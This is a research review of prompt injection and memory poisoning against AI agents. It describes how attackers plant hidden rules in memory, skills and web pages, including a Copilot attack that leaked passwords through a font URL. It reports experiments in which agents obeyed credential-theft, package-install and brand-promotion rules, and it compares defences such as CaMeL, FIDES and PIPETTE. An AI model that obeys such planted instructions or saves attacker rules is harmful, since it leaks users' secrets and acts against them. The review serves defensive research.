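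In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the user's own reply triggers the write. The user uploads a document that looks like a biography of Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Copilot provides one and asks whether it was helpful. If the user answers yes or no, Copilot saves the attacker's rule. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation and reports that it often gets past safeguards that would stop an immediate request. One plausible reason is that the write directly follows a message from the user.

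The saved rule applied to passwords and codes. When the user later mentioned one, Copilot displayed a small web page that requested a font from the attacker's server, with the secret in the font's URL. Copilot's memory was on by default. In one demonstration, a small "Memory updated" notice appeared under the user's message. But according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, memory changes produced no audit log entries, so an employer investigating a leak could not have used that log to find out when the rule was saved or which document it came from.

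Microsoft reported the memory writes as fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the December fix mainly consists of further model training and content filters, which would make a malicious write less likely but still possible. Also in December, Microsoft reported a fix for memory writes in consumer Copilot, and Varonis reported CoSnitch, another way to write to that product's memory. Microsoft patched CoSnitch in August 2026.

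STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces the official record of the Microsoft 365 flaw. The record gives a severity of 5.3 out of 10, lists no exploitation and rates the harm to integrity as "none". The integrity rating fits the leak but not the altered memory, which affected every later conversation until someone removed the entry.

An attacker can tamper with a skill directly, without getting the agent to write anything. In a test that Chang and colleagues summarise, Rehberger took a genuine skill for security advice from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible Unicode characters, so a person who checked the file in an ordinary text view would have seen only the original advice. When a user invoked the altered skill in Claude, the software also loaded the hidden instructions, which directed Claude to run a command of the attacker's choice.

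Chang and colleagues classify this attack as one that doesn't modify the agent, because the invisible text contains an instruction to run a single command and none to make a lasting change. But the problem persists for the user, who in effect made the lasting change by installing the skill. The installed file stays in the agent's stored state, and the agent loads the same instructions every time it uses the skill until someone replaces the file.

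Rehberger found all three of these flaws. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers still use the technique more than attackers do.

### Three experimental designs

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the three stages separately on six models. To test the write stage, they paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as preferring a certain brand, and 200 were about actions, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address. To test the later stages, they placed 400 of the memories in storage and started new sessions, in which half of the tasks were related to the false memory. They used language models to judge whether a saved memory matched the attacker's aim and whether the agent acted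 on it.

Das and colleagues ran the whole attack on a simulated email assistant. The assistant read one malicious email, went through up to 100 harmless sessions and then received a question about the user's finances, health, legal affairs, taxes or identity documents. The attack succeeded only if the assistant emailed all the personal details in that question to the attacker. An automated search improved each malicious email over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested it on new cases. They report the success rate for the whole attack but not for each stage.

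Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for an invented software engineer and put hostile rules into its files themselves, rather than having an agent write them. They then gave Claude Code or Codex ordinary tasks. They ran each combination ten times, and each run was either one session or a sequence of three. In early trials, they had tried to make the agents change these files by showing them outside text, but could not do so reliably.

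### How often the write succeeds

When the models managed their own memory, Pulipaka and colleagues' attack planted false memories about behaviour in 64 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8 percent (GPT-5.5) of cases. For memories about actions, the rates ranged from 6.5 percent on Sonnet 4.6 to 97 percent on GPT-5.4.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack. A simpler version, which put the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded in only 3 percent of cases on GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues found their better version through an automated search. Gadgil and colleagues' failure to plant rules from outside may therefore be due as much to their attacks as to the agents, though they suspect that agents treat instruction files as more privileged than ordinary text.

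In some products, a separate model decides what to save. In Pulipaka and colleagues' version, this memory manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the attacker first had to get the false memory into the reply. This extra step reduced the rate for actions on GPT-5.5 from 91.5 to 46.5 percent. In a smaller test across the six assistants, 24 percent of the attacks succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager and 64 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A company could therefore choose a resistant assistant and still weaken it by adding a cheap, permissive manager.

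The researchers also tried some of their successful laboratory attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each. Because these attacks were already known to work, the result confirms that real products have the weakness but does not estimate how often a new attack would succeed. For the same reason, it does not contradict Sonnet 4.6's low rate for actions.

### Whether the entry returns

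If a product puts every memory into the context, a planted entry is always included. Otherwise, it depends on how the product selects memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose relevant memories, it retrieved the false memories about actions for 94 to 98 percent of related tasks but only 13 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. A similarity search that returned the closest five of 40 to 60 memories retrieved these false memories at least 98 percent of the time, even for unrelated tasks. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance between requests to an agent and memories about how an agent should act.

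The length of the dormant period seems to matter little. Das and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked about as well after 100 harmless sessions as immediately after the email. The order of those sessions mattered more. In one test, the assistant's memory held only the most recent stretch of conversation, and the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times. The attack always worked in 14 of these orderings and much less often in the other six. All the sessions were synthetic, so the success rate could differ with a real user's history.

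An agent that can edit its own files may remove a hostile rule, but it can also recognise an attack and leave the rule in place. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to follow Gadgil and colleagues' credential-theft rule in every trial, yet the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences that repeated the attack. When Opus recognised the brand rule as a probable injection, it usually asked the user whether to delete it, and that rule survived nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 deleted the credential rule in all ten sequences and, in an example the paper quotes, wrote a new rule forbidding credential-stealing code.

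Opus's caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes instructions could delete ones the user wants. But the rule then stays in place for a later session, which may run on a weaker model. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite risk when it moved a hostile instruction about software installation from a notes file into AGENTS.md. It hadn't run the installation, but every new session would now load the instruction.

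### From retrieval to harm

Once a false memory about actions was in the context and related to the task, agents in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60 to 89 percent of cases. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the three stages:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved).

The table applies this formula to memories about actions, for assistants that write their own memories. A separate model selects which memories to retrieve, and the later task is related to the false memory.

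| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 78.9% |

Sonnet 4.6's low result comes almost entirely from the first stage. If its memory already contained the entry, perhaps because another model had written it, the attack would have about a 56 percent chance of success (0.94 × 0.60).

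The products are approximate. Pulipaka and colleagues' own end-to-end rates range from 3.0 to 66.0 percent, so the table is too high for at least one model. Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the memories that are hardest to write are also the ones agents are most likely to use, and the results by goal suggest that this happens. GPT-5.4 saved memories aimed at data theft less often than those aimed at sabotage (26 against 38 percent, averaged over several attacks and defences), but it acted on theft more often when the memory was in context (53 against 46 percent). All six models acted on data theft more often than on any other type of harmful action.

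For unrelated tasks, the result depends mostly on the retrieval method. GPT-5.4 used a false memory in 14 percent of such tasks when it was in the context. The product is 0.97 × 0.13 × 0.14, or 1.8 percent, when a model selects the memories, and 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.14, or 13.3 percent, with the similarity search. An unrelated task is therefore much less dangerous than a related one, but an agent may perform hundreds of them while the entry remains in memory.

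Das and colleagues' complete attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of memory, so each stage must have worked at least 80 percent of the time. With memory switched off, the attacks succeeded in 5 percent of runs. Against GPT-5-mini, success rates ranged from 15 percent with an explicit list of memories to 85 percent with a system that extracts facts from conversations.

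The emails developed against GPT-5-mini were less effective on the larger GPT-5. They worked in 70 percent of runs when the memory system searched old conversations, but in none when it extracted facts. GPT-5 may still be vulnerable with a fact-extracting memory, because the researchers could not afford to develop attacks against GPT-5 directly.

### Harmful rules and ordinary-looking preferences

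The models' resistance to obviously harmful memories often did not extend to false preferences. For memories about behaviour, the same multiplication gives 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69) and 39 percent for GPT-5.4 (0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42). For actions, by contrast, GPT-5.4's product was more than 20 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background. If an assistant's memory falsely records that the user has a medical condition, the assistant will adapt its advice, and the answer will look helpful. The models used invented personal details, such as health conditions, religious practices or financial circumstances, 40 percent of the time across related and unrelated conversations.

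Gadgil and colleagues compared three rules with goals that differ in how harmful they look. The credential-theft rule was for the agent to include code in new Python files to read and print the user's private access key. The rule for unauthorised tool use was to install an old software package with known security flaws. The brand rule was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The table shows the number of successes in ten single-session trials.

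| Model | Credential theft (instruction file) | Unauthorised tool use (notes file) | Brand promotion (behaviour file) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the stronger models in their pairs, never followed the credential rule, though zero in ten trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. They did usually install the flawed package, which looked like an ordinary project requirement. The credential attacks that succeeded would not have completed a theft, because the code printed the key without sending it anywhere.

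Each goal's rule was in a different file, so differences between the columns may partly reflect where the rule was. But the credential rule was in the file that loads automatically, which should have made it more likely to succeed. For Opus and GPT-5.5, the rule's content is therefore the more likely reason it failed.

The brand results are harder to interpret because the rule was insistently worded and contradicted a policy of brand neutrality elsewhere in the workspace. GPT-5.5 always followed the rule, while the Claude models almost never did. Opus's explanation for refusing included both the wording and the conflict, so it might have followed a more natural preference that contradicted no policy.

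Later sessions can make a rule look more or less effective than it is. In a sequence that tested the credential rule twice, Haiku 4.5 followed it in 6 of 10 first sessions and all 10 later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the code from the first session made the rule look like established practice. Deleting the rule would have left that code in the project. For the flawed package, Haiku's successes fell from 8 to 1 only because the package was already on the computer.

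The order of the attacks also affected the results. When the package attack came first, Opus installed the flawed package in 7 of 10 trials and GPT-5.5 in 5 of 10. Neither model installed it when the credential attack came first. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the obviously malicious credential rule made the models suspicious of the package rule. Haiku, however, installed the package in all 10 trials after the credential attack.

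## Experiments that restrict or harden the agent

Experiments with defences can test whether the goals an attacker can achieve depend on the agent's permissions. If they do, removing a permission should block the goals that need it, however the attack is worded, and leave the other goals achievable. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, restrict what outside text can make the agent do. PIPETTE, from November 2026, trains the model to ignore attacks, and filters such as PromptGuard try to remove hostile text before the model reads it.

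### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot rewrite

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, so that the one that reads untrusted text has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to message Bob about a meeting, where Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
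2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the channel's contents in a variable. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the contents and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

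A hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the program is already written. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which only the policy check can catch. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block sending to that address, but it would also block sending to Bob's real address, which comes from the same untrusted channel.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the tags let a company allow email in general but block a particular message because of where its contents came from.

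Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation of plan and data with no policies in force. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents directed by an orchestrator and gave each agent its own CaMeL. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from GPT-4.1 (36.1 to 0.5 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 to 0.4 percent). GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so its results can't show whether the defence helps.

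Every attack that still succeeded exploited the handoff between two agents. CaMeL treated one agent's output as data, but the orchestrator put it into the next agent's instructions, where that agent's privileged model read it as a request. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, text planted in a database of job applicants reached a notification agent this way. The agent sent the summary the user wanted and also emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues then added a separate channel for such data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read, and no attack succeeded on any model. This is good evidence for the theory, because the attacks had worked only where the design reopened an entry point.

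The guarantee also depends on the details of the software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar agent built in a formally defined language and reports holes in CaMeL's defences. It also reports that some types of task were possible only under less strict rules.

### FIDES: labels that decide what the agent may do

Microsoft's FIDES enforces the integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the model choose each step after the previous one finishes. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model a question about it, or open it. If the model opens it, the context takes on the more restrictive label and FIDES blocks many later actions.

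The isolated model lets the assistant add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one, a task that a strict trusted-action rule would otherwise block. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. That answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the assistant act on it. The assistant then passes the meeting's details to the calendar inside a variable. A hostile email could still cause a false yes and a bogus meeting, but it could not make the assistant forward a contract.

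Costa and colleagues attacked several versions of an agent running GPT-4o, using AgentDojo injections that assume the attacker knows the agent's tools:

| Agent | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| No defence | 152 |
| Tools the task seems not to need removed | 20 |
| Untrusted text always hidden from the planner | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 |

After unneeded tools were removed, an attacker could still do whatever the remaining ones allowed. When all untrusted text was hidden from the agent, no injection worked, even though the agent kept its tools and nothing checked its calls. FIDES can expose the agent to untrusted text again by opening a variable, so it needs to check the agent's calls.

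These zeros depend on two choices by the researchers. First, they marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This ruled out attacks through mislabelled sources, which might happen in a real company. Second, they excluded some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including three for FIDES with checks. Across all the agents, the excluded cases were mainly blocked calls, actions the policy allowed and attacks that only changed text.

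Labels are harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a tool such as "send money" has a meaning a policy can refer to, while the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *SPIDES* (2026) has website operators label the elements of each page. On its own test sites, no attack succeeded against any of five models, and the agents needed fewer human approvals than earlier defences with the same guarantees.

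### Training and filtering

Developers can also make the agent's model harder to fool without changing its permissions. The usual method is to have an automated attacker find injections that work, then train the model on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a better attacker doesn't necessarily produce a better defence. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, the attack tool PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks, and another tool, RL-Hammer, on 33 percent. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most successful of three new attacks still worked on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 of 40 after the same training on RL-Hammer's smaller collection. Training on PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

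The likely reason is repetition. Once an attack tool discovers that it can tell the agent the user's task is finished, it reuses the trick in thousands of wordings. PIPETTE therefore gives its automated attacker an extra reward for new techniques:

reward = *s* × (1 − *E*).

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and *E* measures how fully the techniques already found explain the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that only rewords a known technique scores close to 0.

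PIPETTE then trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. During training, the software also compares how likely each word of the agent's output would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it, and rewards words that fit the first. This teaches the agent to carry on with the user's task, whereas cruder training can teach it to give up whenever data looks suspicious.

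He et al. ran five ready-made attacks on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded against PIPETTE in less than 0.5 percent of cases on three of the four models, and in 2.2 percent on the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. The table compares four versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 60 of 97 |
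| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 62 of 97 |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 56 of 97 |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 63 of 97 |

PromptGuard is a classifier that looks for injections in what the agent's tools return. It stopped two of the attacks completely but let through 20 and 31 percent of two others, so its average depends on which attacks the researchers chose. When it detects an attack, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the user needs, so the agent completed fewer tasks under attack with PromptGuard than with no defence. Without an attack, the four versions differed by at most seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

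Persistent attackers did better against PIPETTE. In tests by He and colleagues, two programs rewrote each injection up to about 250 times in response to the agent's behaviour. After training, the stronger program's success rate on 40 tasks fell from 17.5 to 2.5 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, from 70 to 5 percent with Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 percent with GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were known weak spots, as simple attacks had already broken all of them on an undefended Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

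The 10 percent rate represents four of 40 tasks, so the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 23 percent. The attacking programs also ran on a model with only four billion parameters and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might do better. He and colleagues did not run these adaptive attacks on CaMeL, where rewording the injection should help less because the privileged model never reads it.

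### Which goals each defence blocks

Hostile text can falsify the content of a permitted action even when the plan is fixed. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

An experiment in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows the difference between fixing an agent's plan and checking the values in it. The agent writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Without labels, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all during the same banking task. The attacker could not have added a payment to the finished plan, so the attack must have changed a value in it. Labels stopped all four by blocking untrusted values in sensitive places. This protection can also block legitimate tasks. Costa and colleagues list what appears to be the same task, in which the agent has to read a file and schedule a payment according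 to its contents, among those that FIDES blocks even without an attack.

In the next table, "measured" means that an experiment included this kind of attack, and "inferred" means that the conclusion follows from how the defence works. Published AgentDojo rates combine leaks with unauthorised actions, so the first two columns rest on the same measurements. Escalation here has the broad meaning of using rights that the attacker lacks.

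| Defence | Exfiltration | Escalation | State corruption | Falsified content in a permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Blocks nearly all (measured) | Blocks nearly all (measured) | Blocks memory writes that are not in the plan (inferred) | Blocks only values that a policy checks (inferred) |
| FIDES | Blocks (measured) | Blocks (measured) | Blocks memory writes if the policy restricts them (inferred) | Leaves free text open (inferred) |
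| SPA | Blocks (measured) | Blocks (measured) | Blocks (measured, but with a weak test) | Blocks untrusted values in sensitive places (measured in four cases) |
| PIPETTE | Reduces (measured) | Reduces (measured) | Probably reduces writes (inferred) | Leaves plain false statements open (inferred) |
| PromptGuard | Reduces (measured) | Reduces (measured) | Misses notes already in memory if it checks only tool results (inferred) | Leaves plain false statements open (inferred) |

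PIPETTE and PromptGuard both look for instructions. An invoice with the wrong account number contains none, so neither has much to detect.

### Why memory needs its own controls

Rules about data flows can permit every step of the earlier attack with the false archive address. The permitted-flow rule allows the assistant to save the note because nobody outside the company receives anything. Saving the note breaks the trusted-action rule only if the company has classed it as a consequential action.

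If the note has lost its label by the time a later session loads it, the assistant's decision to send a contract to the archive counts as trusted, and the rule allows it. Chang and colleagues say this is not a weakness in the information-flow defence itself. They conclude that a company also needs controls on what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses stored state.

SPA controls the reuse of earlier results by storing each one with its label and showing later planners only a description of it. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. SPA retrieves the number only when the plan runs, and the number is still marked as untrusted, so SPA can refuse the payment.

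Controls on writing are still needed when stored items are labeled. Many assistants load their notes directly into the context because they need to read a user's preferences to follow them. In such an assistant, one untrusted note would make every later context untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block important work until someone deleted the note, which is all that an attacker seeking only to disrupt the company would need. A check when the agent saves the note, such as asking the user to confirm it, would prevent this.

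Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of runs without labels and 0.2 percent with them. The 0.2 percent represents about two runs. AgentDojo recorded a success in two runs where SPA had rejected the plan, so the true number may be zero. When the researchers switched labels off and let later planners read the stored contents, the rate rose only to 0.6 percent.

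These low rates are weak evidence that stored text is harmless, because the attack was not designed to work through memory. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this limitation. Das and colleagues developed emails specifically for memory, and those succeeded far more often.

### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to strict rules is that they make agents less useful. In Costa and colleagues' tests without attacks, the undefended GPT-4o agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across AgentDojo's four areas, while FIDES with policy checks completed 50 percent. SPA's labels reduced the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent on the original benchmark and from 62.5 to 35 percent on the version with several requests. On a different benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points,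 and that their extra protection between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points.

The loss depends on the type of work. FIDES lost 16 points on office tasks and 29 on travel, but about 46 on both banking and Slack, a workplace chat service. Costa and colleagues found that the next step depends on what the agent reads in 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but in over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. An assistant that mostly summarises and forwards messages would therefore lose much less than one that carries out requests it finds in them.

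Some of the loss comes from models that handle the restrictions badly. FIDES completed 41 percent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the loss from CaMeL was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, compared with 21.6 on average. Better models can't remove the whole loss, because the rules also forbid some things users want.

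Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair, because a careful company would not let an undefended agent act without supervision. It would require a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running o3-mini finished with no human approval:

- an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action: 24.3 percent
- the same agent with labels, asking only when a call breaks a rule: 35.5 percent
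- FIDES: 50.1 percent
- Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES: 59.1 percent

Prudentia gives the model the labels and rules that apply, so the model can look for a plan that doesn't break the rules. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 73 percent of tasks, compared with 76 percent for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals.

The reply is convincing for companies that check each action. It is less convincing for the many users who let their agents act without asking, since for them the fair comparison is still with the undefended agent. Relying on the count also assumes that people approve the right calls, but Kolluri and colleagues themselves warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking.

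Strict rules can help an agent complete more tasks during an attack. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites containing injections. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. With GPT-4o on Reddit, it completed 56 percent of tasks, compared with 36 percent for the ordinary agent. Prudentia needed no approvals because it could do these tasks without reading what strangers had written.

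## Attacks and malicious components observed in the field

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the attacker's goal. Evidence about what real attackers want comes from searches of the public web, reviews of the tools and skills that people install in their agents, and a few incidents with a known victim. The most common goal differs between these sources, mainly because they cover different places. Much of the data comes from security companies, most of which sell protection against the threats they report.

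### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published one of the two web scans that Help Net Security reported on. The scan covered Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then judged whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Most of the software's initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

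Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others asked assistants to add context to a summary, recommend a business or leave the site alone. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one it shows was a website author's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine, but Google thinks these commands are unlikely to work. It gives no counts for these categories. Google sells both AI assistants and security services, so it could gain from either understating or overstating the threat.

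Google also reports that malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because chance could easily explain a rise from 50 pages to 66 but probably not one from 500 to 660. The snapshots also vary in size, so a larger snapshot could account for some of the increase unless Google corrected for this.

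Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They are academic and independent researchers, and their paper promotes no product. They processed about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They found 31,206 passages that matched one of 3,963 typical phrases, and confirmed 15,387 of them as instructions to an AI system. The table shows what the instructions were for. The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an instruction can have several purposes.

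| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
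| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted the AI system's hidden instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 instructions, listed under disruption in the table, were meant to make the AI system run a command, such as one to delete a database.

Site operators planted 78 percent of these instructions on their own sites, while comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.4 percent. Many operators apparently wanted to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Such an instruction can still meet Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect injection, because it comes from an unauthenticated source and doesn't serve the user's task. But counting every such operator as an attacker would greatly exaggerate the amount of crime.

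The counts also depend on what is counted as one item. One template, which tells AI systems to send users to a particular website, accounts for 1,262 of the instructions, all on a single host. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* counts what appears to be the same site as one payload.

Sewani works for Forcepoint, which sells software that blocks such pages. He selected ten examples from live websites in April 2026, but does not say how long the search lasted or how many pages it covered. Two were written to get money, one through a $5,000 PayPal payment and the other through a donation link. Two promoted a site or its author, and two were written to make the AI system refuse to answer. Of the other four, one was written to obtain a secret API key, one to delete files, one to direct the agent to an administrator's page and one to manipulate the agent's output.

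Sewani concludes that attackers are using indirect injection as a weapon, but he names no agent that obeyed any of the ten. Some of them look like jokes or exercises. One of the two refusal instructions offers a poem about corn as an alternative, and the code around the other labels it "AI funnies". The page with the API key request also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in a security contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. The payment instruction is more worrying because it specifies an amount, a recipient and the steps to follow.

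The site with the PayPal instruction also appears in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published a month earlier, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells web filtering. The most common attacker goals in Unit 42's data were irrelevant output (28.6 percent), data destruction (14.2 percent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 percent). *Fooling AI Agents* does not state how many cases or what period these percentages cover.

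In December 2025, Unit 42 reported its best example of a criminal use, a scam page advertising "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it, and the attacker wanted nothing else from the system. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked.

Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. A comment telling an AI system to delete its database therefore gets the highest rating, "critical", even if agents are unlikely to obey it. The ratings are useful for describing intent but don't estimate risk.

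Khodayari and colleagues tested whether planted instructions work by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Most of these instructions are meant to produce nonsense or a changed answer, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would send a file to a stranger.

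An agent reading random pages would rarely encounter any of these instructions. In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages contained one, or about eight in a million. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one about every four months. Only ten pages in the whole study had an instruction to steal data, and even if all ten were in Common Crawl, the agent would come across one about every 330 years.

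Real agents do not choose pages at random, however, and an attacker with a particular target can send an email or a calendar invitation, which web scans don't cover. The scans also search for familiar phrases, so they mostly find crude attacks. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI assistant, and all of these searches would probably have missed it. The choice of search phrases also partly explains Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99 percent of the instructions try to override the AI system's task.

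### Malicious tools and skills

Theft is much more common among the components that people install in their agents. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells protection for software supply chains, reviewed 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22 percent of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious and 26 percent of the flagged skills. It also reports that 44 percent, apparently of the flagged skills, contained instructions for agents to send data out.

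These percentages are not shares of all components. If Ox had flagged one skill in a hundred, for instance, only about one skill in 385 would contain injection or tool poisoning. If the 44 percent and 26 percent figures both refer to flagged skills, Ox must have found many instructions to send data out that it did not class as injection. Some may have been legitimate, since a skill that posts reports to a chat channel also has to send data out.

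None of the flagged skills ran code during installation, compared with 16 percent of the flagged MCP servers. The attacker can have the agent carry out the attack, since it already has the user's permissions. A company that checks new components only for malicious code could therefore miss the attack. Comparing versions would often miss it too, because 82 percent were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

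OpenClaw, an open-source agent program released in January 2026, lets users add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, which researchers have studied particularly closely. Microsoft cites 336 malicious plugins found there, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, scanned 3,984 skills and found critical security issues in 534, or 13 percent. Its human reviewers singled out 76, or 2 percent.

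Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a review of 221 OpenClaw skills. The review found that 70 percent requested more credentials than they needed and 43 percent contained patterns that could allow command injection. Check Point sells AI security products. The figures mostly describe careless design, which an attacker could exploit but which does not show that a skill's author meant harm.

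The same report also describes a deliberate theft campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed 44 malicious skills in the marketplace. The skills had more than 12,500 downloads. According to Check Point Research, they quietly installed a program that steals credentials. The report does not count the accounts the thieves took over, and the number of downloads may overstate the number of victims because researchers and automated scanners download skills too.

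These OpenClaw figures should not be added together. The reviews covered the same marketplace, so some of Microsoft's 336 plugins may also be among Snyk's 76 skills or the 44 from ClawHavoc.

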